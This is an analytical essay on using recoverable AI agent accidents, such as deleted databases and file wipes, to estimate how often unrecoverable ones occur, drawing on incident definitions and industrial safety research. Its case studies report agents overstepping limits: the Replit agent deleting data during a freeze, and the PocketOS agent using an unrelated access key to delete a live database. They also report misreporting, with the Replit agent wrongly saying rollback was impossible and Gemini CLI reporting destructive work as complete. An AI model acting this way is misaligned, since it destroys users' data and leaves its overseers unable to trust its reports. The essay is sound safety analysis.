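# Using recoverable AI agent accidents to forecast unrecoverable ones

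## The forecast and the assumptions behind it

In April 2026 an AI agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered it, and Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS had all its data back. What can we learn from such an accident about a future deletion that nobody manages to reverse?

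Specialists in nuclear power, road safety and insurance have long had to estimate how often rare disasters will happen, and they do so from records of milder, more common events. Applying this method to AI agents means using recoverable accidents to estimate how often unrecoverable ones will happen. The calculation is simple, but some of the assumptions behind it are doubtful.

### Terms

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines AI agents as systems "that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". An agent is usually a language model connected to tools. It runs commands, edits files, calls online services or sends messages, and chooses its next step based on the results. An accident occurs when an agent's action damages something its user wanted to keep and no attacker is involved. Leaving out attacks excludes much of the published material on agent failures. Of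 the 487 public disclosures that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered in *The Agent Incident Registry*, only 92 were safety failures not triggered by an adversary.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but was stopped in time, as when a server refuses an agent's delete command. A restored accident is one that caused harm, such as the loss of data, but whose damage somebody later undid in full, even if some delay or cost remained. An unrecovered loss is an accident whose direct damage nobody undid or could undo.

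Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show the difference between a recovered and an unrecovered loss. An agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files were recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In the other case, an agent with access to the production server for the Swedish edition of the television contest *The Challenge* reportedly deleted the finished season weeks before its release, and the backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again, but the original edit is an unrecovered loss. The broadcaster, TV4,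 blamed "the human factor" and not AI, so one could dispute whether this was an agent accident.

Severity is the size of the harm from one accident, measured in money, records, people or time. Exposure is the amount of activity over which accidents are counted. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For agents, the unit of exposure might be a run (one task from start to finish), a single action or an hour of work.

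### Irreversibility in the official definitions

Public bodies instead mainly distinguish harm that happened from harm that could have happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard, a category that includes near misses, is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

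A serious AI incident involves the same kinds of harm, but more severe: death or serious harm to health, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property. The definition requires irreversibility only for disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be "serious and irreversible" to qualify. Reversibility otherwise appears only in an annex, as one of eleven dimensions along which a reporting system might classify harm.

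Under these definitions, the PocketOS deletion became an incident when the database was deleted, and the recovery did not change that. The OECD's news-based monitor lists it as an incident. Its AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still contains the words "significant data loss", probably because software writes each summary when an event enters the monitor, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, includes the recovery. A researcher sorting accidents into restored and unrecovered could therefore classify this event either way, depending on which collection they used.

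European law comes closer to the distinction the forecast requires. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible. Its examples include the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, "that cannot be reliably restored or reconstructed". Providers must report such a disruption within two days, and under the guidance they should file an initial report if they do not yet know whether the damage is permanent. This is sensible, since the PocketOS deletion still looked permanent to the company's founder on the second day. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft, and the first of the Act's rules for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027.

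Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, go further and make irreversibility a separate criterion for harm that crosses borders. They assess it in four layers: whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical state and restore the state of society. In a restored accident, as defined above, the technical state has been restored but the state of society may not have been.

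Sources also classify near misses differently. The OECD counts them as hazards, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, alongside events that did harm, and note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Adding up "incidents" from sources with different definitions would mix refused commands with destroyed databases, and the share of events that end in permanent loss would fall only because the definitions differ.

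### The formula

The forecast rests on one equation:

unrecovered losses = exposure × chance of a damaging action per unit of exposure × q

The last factor, q, is the loss probability, the chance that a damaging action, once it has happened, ends in an unrecovered loss. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so any error in the result must come from the numbers people put into it.

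Road-safety researchers break down deaths the same way, as the product of the amount of traffic, the crashes per unit of traffic and the deaths per crash. They separate these factors because each can change for its own reasons. *Risk of road traffic injury in Norway 1970–2022* reports a decline of more than 70% in the risk of injury for most groups of road users, and offers five possible explanations. Accidents that could injure someone may have become less likely, vehicles may protect people better in an accident, and medical care may save more of the injured. Official statistics may also have come to miss more injuries, and estimates of how much people travel may be wrong, either of which would lower the measured risk without making anyone safer.

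Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts of AI incidents invite the same confusion, because they mix how readily incidents are reported, how widely the systems are used and how often they cause harm per unit of exposure. A rising count may therefore reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more press coverage. They propose starting with a question in a fixed form that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm and over what period. For agents, the question might be: among stores of data that people want to keep and that agents have permission to alter, how many do agents destroy beyond recovery per year?

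### An invented example

Suppose people start one million agent runs in a year, and a collection of reported accidents contains 40 accidental deletions from those runs. Users recovered everything in 36 cases but not in the other 4. These figures are invented, and the number of runs is the hardest to obtain in reality. The registry that Kumar and colleagues built has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, and they decline to estimate failure rates from it.

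The naive forecast uses the counts in the collection without correcting them. Agents make 40 damaging deletions per million runs, and 4 of those 40 are unrecovered, so q, the unrecovered share, is 10%, and the rate is 4 unrecovered losses per million runs. If people start five million runs next year, the forecast is 20 unrecovered losses. Calculating the rate requires the number of runs, but calculating q does not, because q is a fraction of the accidents themselves.

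The forecast includes restored accidents because unrecovered losses are too few to give a precise rate. If accidents happen independently of one another, a count of 4 has a standard error of about 50%, and a count of 40 has one of about 16%. Counting only losses would mean waiting for ten million runs, and letting 40 sets of data be permanently destroyed, to know the rate of losses as precisely as the rate of deletions.

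In the naive reading, however, the restored accidents don't improve the forecast. Multiplying 40 deletions by 4/40 gives back 4, the number of losses anyone could have counted directly, and the result is just as uncertain as that count. The larger count gives a more precise estimate of how often agents delete things by accident, but q still depends on only four losses. Misclassifying a single restored accident as a loss would raise q from 10% to 12.5%, and a reader of the OECD summary might well make that mistake with PocketOS.

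Restored accidents become useful for forecasting when q is estimated from other data. Suppose a company's agents have caused 12 deletions, all of them restored. Counting losses directly gives a forecast of zero, which no careful manager would believe. If tests show that the company's backups fail to restore one time in twenty, the formula gives 0.6 losses for the same amount of activity. Estimating the factors separately also helps when they change at different rates. If runs rise to five million while hosting companies introduce a delay before deletion that cuts q to 5%, the forecast becomes 10 losses instead of 20. Someone who had recorded only the 4 losses could not make that correction, because the delay reduces the share of deletions that are permanent without changing the number of deletions.

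### The five premises

Using the 40 accidents to forecast unrecovered losses, and the harm they will do, requires five premises:

1. Restored accidents and unrecovered losses have the same causes, so that the 36 deletions that ended well are evidence about deletions that will not.
2. The loss probability q is measurable, which takes a clear rule for when an accident counts as restored and enough likeness between accidents for one figure to describe them.
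3. Severity follows a known pattern, so that the sizes of past losses indicate how large a future one could be.
4. The reporting probability, meaning the chance that an accident becomes public and enters a collection, is known for restored accidents and for unrecovered losses.
5. The future resembles the past in the agents themselves, the tasks people give them and the barriers, such as separate backups, that keep a damaging action from becoming a permanent loss.

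The cases of Baude and the Swedish broadcaster make it seem plausible that recoverable and unrecoverable accidents share causes. In each, by the published account, an agent deleted finished work, and whether it could be recovered depended on a backup the agent had no part in. If that is typical, the two kinds of accident differ only in whether there was a working backup. But an agent that can reach the backups may do a different kind of damage, and deletions that can be reversed through Dropbox would then be poor evidence about that damage.

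Some forecasts don't need all five. A forecast of only the number of losses can leave out severity. Forecasting the harm requires it, because the 4 losses in the example might be four folders of old drafts, or three such folders and a hospital's records.

The forecast is more uncertain than any one of its inputs because their errors multiply. Mengesha and colleagues describe the uncertainty of a quantity by a factor u, where the true value has a 95% probability of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Suppose u is 3 for next year's exposure, for the rate of damaging actions and for q, and the central forecast is 4 losses. If the three errors are independent and log-normally distributed, as Mengesha and colleagues assume for each error, the combined factor is 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7, and the forecast ranges from 0.6 to 27 losses. If the errors are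 perfectly correlated, the factor is 27 and the range is 0.15 to 108. The errors could well be correlated. For instance, if people come to trust agents more, they may start more runs and also grant wider permissions, including permission to delete backups. For estimates drawn from experts, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no figure once the plausible range exceeds two orders of magnitude. By that standard, the second forecast is too wide to publish.

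## What it means for an accident to be recovered

Estimating q requires sorting accidents into restored accidents and unrecovered losses. This is difficult because people use "recovered" in at least four senses, and because the right label for an accident can change over days or months.

### Four senses of "recovered"

An action is reversible if the system it acts on offers a way to undo it. We can check this before anything goes wrong. In early April 2026, people who deleted a volume (a virtual disk, such as one holding a database) on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A program could delete the same volume through Railway's API, which lets software send commands to the company's servers. Railway (2026) wrote in its changelog of 1 May that these API deletions had taken effect immediately, "with no recovery path".

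An accident is reversed if someone got back what the agent destroyed. People don't always reverse reversible actions. For example, someone who deletes a volume on the website and notices on the third day is too late to undo it. The opposite happened with PocketOS, where the agent used the API, which had no undo, and Railway recovered the database anyway.

An accident that is completely reversed can still cause hours offline, lost trade and recovery work. While PocketOS was without its database, some car rental firms could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Restoring the database did not undo that disruption, but the PocketOS accident still counts as restored.

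Some harm cannot be undone by any restoration. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the example of an email that nobody can make unread after the wrong person has read it. The harm from leaked secrets can also be permanent. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can make it useless by changing it. But a patient whose medical record an agent has posted online cannot get a new medical history, so the loss is unrecovered even though no data is missing.

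A backup protects against deletion because a copy of a file is as good as the original, but it doesn't prevent disclosure, and each extra copy could itself leak. The seven best-documented cases below are all deletions, so even a perfect estimate of q from them would not apply to agents that send messages or handle secrets.

### Four cases in which the data came back

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune reported that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back; Fortune reported only that he recovered the data "manually". Lemkin later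 told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim. The rollback was a working barrier against permanent loss, but it would not have helped if Lemkin had kept believing the agent.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, came closer to a permanent loss. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev published as alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website on 26 February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud servers based on a file listing what already exists. Against the agent's advice, Grigorev had put both sites in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and started creating duplicates.

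Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete the duplicates. While it did, Grigorev copied over the files from the old computer. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, which included the live course platform, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command. This deleted 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic snapshots (saved copies of the database).

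Grigorev paid Amazon Web Services (AWS), the hosting company, for faster support, which added about 10% to the bill. AWS staff confirmed that the database and its snapshots were gone, but they found one snapshot that Grigorev could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Without it, Grigorev writes, the data from older courses "would have been a permanent loss".

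Grigorev calls the recovery full, but the nightly snapshot ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If AWS restored that snapshot, it would not include anything students submitted in the 21 hours between. Grigorev mentions no missing work, so perhaps none was lost, or AWS restored a later snapshot. A count of the restored rows can't show whether any are missing without a count from before the deletion.

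On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a test version of PocketOS's software when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found a Railway access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume that turned out to hold the live database. Live Science reported that the founder, Jer Crane, believed the backups were gone too and began rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. In Abdelwahab's account, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore the data.

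The simplest recovery was William Baude's. Tom's Hardware reported that Baude, a Chicago law professor, recovered his files through Dropbox, which keeps deleted files for a limited time so that users can restore them.

### Partial recovery, no recovery and a doubtful case

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which the software empties and rebuilds, and the agent named the live database as the shadow. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, this reset all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and almost 130 entries on software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because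 the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database did not include them.

The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Because the recovery was incomplete, the strict definition counts this as an unrecovered loss, though many people would call it a recovery. Neither label shows how much was lost, which matters to a forecast. A share, such as "90% of records restored", would be more useful, but Antipov gives no figure and the developer may never have worked one out.

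The worst reported outcome is from September 2026. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair a program for analysing historical stock options, and to work only on a copy, or "mirror", of the project. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. During the last, the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted the files there.

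The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to its log. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror and that the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files. The script also damaged the project's history in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

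Nobody has reported a recovery or independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The story comes from a Reddit post that its author or a moderator has since removed, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" when reporting it. Readers suggested file-recovery software and the shadow copies that Windows sometimes keeps, but the developer had little reason to announce it if either worked.

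The deletion of the television season was probably not an agent accident. The claim that an agent deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge* came from the newspaper Aftonbladet, which cited unnamed sources (Gil 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the agent's role as disputed on the day the story broke. The latest report, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026), says that an investigation by the broadcaster, TV4, found that a human error deleted the show and that no AI was involved. TV4 is not neutral, since it commissioned the show, but a named programme director and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources. A count of agent accidents should leave this case out, or at least mark it as doubtful.

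It does illustrate the difference between restoring something and making it again. Recutting the season from the raw footage has moved the premiere from November into 2027. The European Commission's draft guidance would apparently treat the loss as reversible, since it accepts reconstruction as well as restoration. A good reconstruction of a customer list is as useful as the original, but most of the value of an edit that took hundreds of days was in the work that went into it.

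The table sets out all seven cases according to the latest reports.

| Accident | What was destroyed | Barrier left | Who restored it | Never regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live data on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The platform's rollback function | Jason Lemkin, against the agent's advice | No data known to be missing |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 (published in March) | 2.5 years of course submissions, plus snapshots | A snapshot that only AWS could see | AWS staff, after 24 hours | A day of service; money for faster support |
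| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and, as it first seemed, its backups | Copies held by Railway | Railway, within three days | Service to rental firms during the outage; work spent rebuilding records |
| Claude Opus 5 database, July 2026 | All 22 tables of a personal website | Backups and data in other places | The developer, in part | Some of the data; time spent rebuilding the site |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | 48,218 project files and the local Git history | No up-to-date remote copy | Nobody, as far as is known | The files, unless recovery software worked |
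| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (probably human error) | Finished edit of a season | Raw footage; the backup had failed | Nobody; the editors are recutting it | The original edit and the November premiere |
| William Baude, November 2026 | A year of lecture notes and a syllabus | Deleted files kept by Dropbox | Recovered through Dropbox | No files known to be missing |

### A label that changes with time

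The PocketOS accident was labelled in three different ways in its first seven months. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane's first contacts with Railway indicated that Railway could not recover the database or any backups. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware described it as restored "apparently in full". In November the OECD entry still recorded the data as lost, and its 30-hour figure for the outage may also predate the recovery.

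The entry for DataTalks.Club has the same fault. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* reports that Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data but does not mention that he recovered it, although he announced the recovery near the top of the post that made the accident public. News coverage may have contributed to the error. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* goes on to say that the records "were nuked in an instant", and only the line below it mentions "a happy ending of sorts".

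First verdicts seem to lean towards permanent loss. The Replit agent ruled out a rollback, AWS staff told Grigorev that all the snapshots were gone, and Railway at first gave Crane no hope. All three were wrong. These cases don't prove that early verdicts are usually wrong, because journalists have less reason to write a second article when the data stays lost. But a researcher who labels accidents in the first day or two will overstate q.

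An agent's own report is especially weak evidence. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which deleted them, and reported that this stage of the work was complete. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it could not find the files. Gemini's report was too optimistic, whereas Replit's agent had been too pessimistic.

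Labels on support forums can be wrong in either direction too. In May 2026, a user reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had deleted an entire database. An automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", meaning that the agent had proposed it but nobody had applied it. If so, this was a near miss and no data was ever missing.

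Other threads have the opposite problem. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo describes how the same kind of agent deleted a disk with about 400 MB of production backups. The user later marked the thread "Solved", although nobody had replied. They may have found the data or given up. A program that collected these threads and treated "Solved" as "restored" would count this one as a recovery either way.

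Labelling alone can move the share of unrecovered losses in these cases from 0 to 71%. Leaving out the television season, two of the remaining six accidents (33%) are unrecovered losses under the strict definition: the website that the developer only partly restored, and the 48,000 files. Counting the website as restored lowers the share to one in six, or 17%, and it falls to zero if the developer later recovered the files. But a researcher who kept the television season and copied the OECD's labels for PocketOS and DataTalks.Club would find five losses in seven accidents, or 71%. Seven famous cases are not a representative sample, so none of these figures is an estimate of q.

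Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died. They call the unfinished cases "censored" and still use the time each patient was observed without an outcome. Accident collections could do the same by dating each label and keeping "no recovery reported yet" separate from "permanently lost". The 48,000 files belong in the first category. Judging every accident at a fixed time, such as 30 days after the deletion, would also make accidents from different years comparable. With a 30-day cut-off, both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS would count as restored.

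### Recovery by design and recovery by luck

Even with the right labels, a past recovery helps a forecast only if it indicates what will happen next time. Baude's files were recovered because Dropbox offers to restore deleted files. Grigorev's data was recovered because AWS happened to have a snapshot that he didn't know about and couldn't access. Both accidents count as restored, but only Baude could have predicted the outcome beforehand.

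An accident is recovered by design if a barrier meant to undo that kind of damage was already in place and the person who needed it could use it. It is recovered by luck if recovery depended on something nobody had promised for that purpose, such as a hidden copy or an engineer's extra effort. A practical test is whether someone reading the documentation the day before the accident would have concluded that the data could be recovered.

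A deletion eleven days earlier shows that PocketOS fails this test. On 13 April 2026, a Railway customer was trying to fix a database that would not start and deleted the wrong volume, with the same API command that the PocketOS agent later used. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread that doesn't mention an AI agent, the customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and quoted documentation that said so. A bot later marked this thread "Solved" too, because nobody had posted in it for a while.

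The same command, on the same platform, in the same month, led to a full recovery for one customer and a refusal for another. If Railway kept disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, it may have had a copy of the refused customer's data too. The difference may have been publicity, since Crane's post had spread widely on X and Hacker News before Railway published its account. But the last disaster backup could also have been too old to help, or the refused customer could have got the data back through another channel, since the employee mentions a duplicate thread. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so the same accident should now be recoverable by design.

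For a customer, being rescued by a provider's hidden copies is still luck, because the customer can't estimate how often those copies would work. Railway's disaster backups were there to protect against hardware failures and natural disasters, and nothing obliged the company to use them for somebody who had sent a valid command to delete a volume. The providers could make that estimate, since AWS and Railway keep their copies on purpose and a provider that has rescued one customer may well rescue the next.

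The distinction splits q into two parts. Let f be the chance that the planned barriers fail to bring the data back, and g the chance that something unplanned then does. The loss probability is

q = f × (1 − g)

A company can measure how often its backups fail by regularly trying to restore them, which Grigorev admits to not having done fully before the accident. It has no comparable test for how often luck would fail to rescue the data after that. Suppose, for illustration, that backups fail in 5% of accidents. If luck rescues the data in four out of five of those cases, 1% of accidents end in permanent loss, and if luck never helps, 5% do. For a company with no separate backup, the figures would be 20% and 100%. A company with poor backups should therefore take little comfort from the recoveries of others.

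Planned barriers also fail more often than their owners expect. Grigorev had automatic snapshots, but the command that deleted the database also deleted them. TV4 had a backup system for its edited show, but it failed the one time it was needed. The existence of a recovery plan is therefore a poor substitute for f, because the plan has to survive the action that destroys the data.

If only recovery by design counts, two of the six probable agent accidents were restored, Replit and Baude. Replit is debatable, since Lemkin had to ignore the agent to use the rollback. The other four would be unrecovered losses, which is 67% of the cases, compared with 33% under the strict count of actual outcomes. The OECD's outdated labels happen to give the same 67% for these six cases. Those labels are wrong about what happened to PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but they roughly match what the two companies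 could have counted on.

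## Whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes

The first premise is that restored accidents and unrecovered losses have the same causes and differ only in what happened afterwards. Safety researchers call the equivalent idea for workplaces the common-cause hypothesis. If near misses, minor injuries and deaths share their causes, studying the more frequent minor events helps prevent deaths. Researchers have argued about this since the 1930s, although much of the argument has been about a different question.

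### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that minor and severe accidents have the same causes goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw these figures as a triangle. In a chart in the first edition, Heinrich stated that all 330 accidents have the same cause.

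The 1 at the top of the triangle is a major injury, though many people take it to be a death. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich counted an injury as major if anyone reported it to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. Minor injuries were scratches and bruises that needed only first aid. A cut that needed a doctor and a fatal fall would both have been major, so the ratio gives no figure for deaths.

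Nobody can check the data either. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed his description of the accidents without explaining why. In the second edition the 330 accidents became "similar", and in the third they all involved "the same person". The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, added that the ratio came from a study of over 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents without injury, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept files on so many.

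*Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives much larger figures for the same triangle. It lists 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 were major and 48,334 minor. These are almost exactly the numbers you get by splitting 50,000 injuries in the ratio 1 to 29 and adding 500,000 accidents without injury. Somebody probably calculated them from the ratio, in which case they are not evidence for it.

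Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was separate from the ratio. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes how Heinrich assigned causes to 50,000 accidents and found a similar mix of causes at all three levels of injury. But he allowed only one cause per accident and apparently assigned them all himself. Later editions of his book omit this analysis, and the fifth rejects its conclusion. Electricity, for example, accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of milder injuries.

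### Fewer injuries without fewer deaths

The main objection to Heinrich is that reducing minor accidents has not always reduced deaths. *Worker fatalities at 8-year high* (Mehta, 2018) reports that the rate of workplace incidents in the United States fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016. Yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. This is limited evidence, because the first figure is a rate and the second is a count, which rises when more people are working. CSRA's *Safety in the Boardroom* compares two rates, and reports that the rate of recordable injuries has declined while the rate of deaths has hardly changed for over a decade.

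In other data, severe accidents also fell, but more slowly. Manuele cites US insurance data for 1999 to 2003, in which claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. The fifth edition of Heinrich's book reports that over 40 years the frequency of accidents fell by 80%, and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by 67%. The book describes this as only a partial success, but Wright reasonably replies that it looks like a considerable success.

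All this refutes a fixed ratio of minor to severe accidents, but not the claim that they share causes. Wright argues that critics and supporters alike have confused the two claims, and gives the example of a level crossing. A train may hit a car because the warning lights failed or because the driver tried to beat the train. Whether anyone dies depends on other things, such as the train's speed. Slower trains would therefore mean fewer deaths per collision, even if collisions kept happening for the same reasons. In the forecast, this corresponds to a change in q.

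Studies in other settings have found different ratios. Wright reports that Frank Bird analysed 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found a ratio of 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Accidents involving railway maintenance workers hardly fit a triangle, because a passing train tends either to miss a worker or to kill them.

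### Which minor accidents predict deaths

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more accidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next, partly because bigger mines have more accidents of every kind. The table shows how much one extra accident multiplied the odds of a death, before and after the researchers controlled for hours worked and the other types of accident.

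| One extra accident of this type | Odds of a death next year | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing medical treatment only | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Events in which nobody got hurt predict deaths, although most injuries don't. Yorio and Moore suggest this may be because the harmless events had more in common with the deadly ones. About 75% of the harmless events were unplanned falls of the roof or the rock face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore call this explanation speculative because they did not compare causes.

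It would also explain why *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths in 17 years of data. That rate counts a sprained ankle and a fall from scaffolding equally. If only some injuries happen the way deaths do, counting them all together could hide the connection. Wright describes a Dutch chemical plant where almost all the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs. Making the stairs safer would reduce that plant's injury rate but not its risk of an explosion.

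### Comparing the causes directly

A proper test of the hypothesis compares the causes of mild and severe accidents, not their numbers. Wright did this with 240 events from one UK train company: 17 that killed or injured someone, 25 that caused damage and 198 near misses. Wright assigned causes to each event from a list of 21, including inattention, fatigue and poor training, and made 750 assignments in total. Investigators look harder at serious accidents and tend to find more causes, so Wright compared the percentage of assignments that went to each cause within each level of severity.

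The shares differed significantly for only three of the 21 causes. Problems with procedures made up 17% of the causes of deaths and injuries but 7% of the causes of near misses. The figures were 7.7% and 0.7% for training, and 10% and 2% for errors of knowledge. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

"Qualified" is the right word, because a test on 17 serious events can easily miss a real difference. In Wright's averages, technical faults made up about 5% of the causes of deaths and injuries and 14% of the causes of near misses, yet even this gap was not statistically significant. The three differences that Wright did find may reflect how the events were investigated rather than what caused them. The most serious accidents went through formal inquiries, while Wright's information on many of the others came from less thorough investigations by drivers'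 managers or from drivers' own confidential reports. Managers may have blamed training and procedures because those are what they can change.

*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents and near misses at one UK railway company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) then tested whether the two have the same causes, using cases in which Dutch trains had passed a stop signal, and found the same pattern of causes in both. Its result may have been clearer because it covered only one type of event.

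Wright also reviews a study of 371 blood transfusion errors. The causes of near misses and actual events did not differ significantly where the harm was serious or could have been, but they did differ among events that had no ill effects. The study used a very strict threshold for significance, so it could have missed differences among the serious events.

The hypothesis therefore looks plausible for mild and severe versions of the same type of accident, but weak for accidents in general. Whether a train that passes a stop signal meets another train depends on the track layout, but the driver may have missed the signal for the same reason in both cases. Similarly, an agent may delete a database for the same reason whether or not there is a separate backup, but the backup affects whether the data can be recovered.

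### A restored and an unrecovered deletion

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* provides three categories for comparing the causes of agent accidents. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access or misleading information. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term "cognitive" describes behaviour here and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

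The table applies the framework to the restored deletion at DataTalks.Club and to the apparently unrecovered loss of 48,000 files.

| | DataTalks.Club | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Unknown; the agent was Claude Code | Unknown; the agent was Claude Code |
| Contextual factors | A list of servers that included the live platform | Links from an old copy into the real project |
| Cognitive error | Treating everything on the list as a duplicate | Treating the linked folders as part of the copy |
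| What the action also damaged | Automatic snapshots | The project's local Git history |
| What remained | A snapshot held by AWS | No up-to-date copy elsewhere |

The two accidents had very similar causes. In both, the agent set out to delete a copy and also deleted the original, because the two were connected. The outcomes differed because of the factor in the last row, which played no part in the agent's mistake. On this evidence, we can learn something from the restored accident about how the unrecovered one happened.

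The comparison is still tentative. The agent may have overlooked the links between the folders, or it may have seen them and misunderstood what they did. Investigators would need the agent's activity logs to tell which happened, and public incident databases don't contain them. The system factors are even harder to establish, because the developers used the same product seven months apart and the model behind it may have changed.

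### When the action also removes the backup

The cause of the action and the cause of the loss are separate only if the action does not affect the barriers. In both deletions above, the action also damaged copies that might have restored the data. A backup that the agent can delete should therefore not count as a separate barrier when estimating q.

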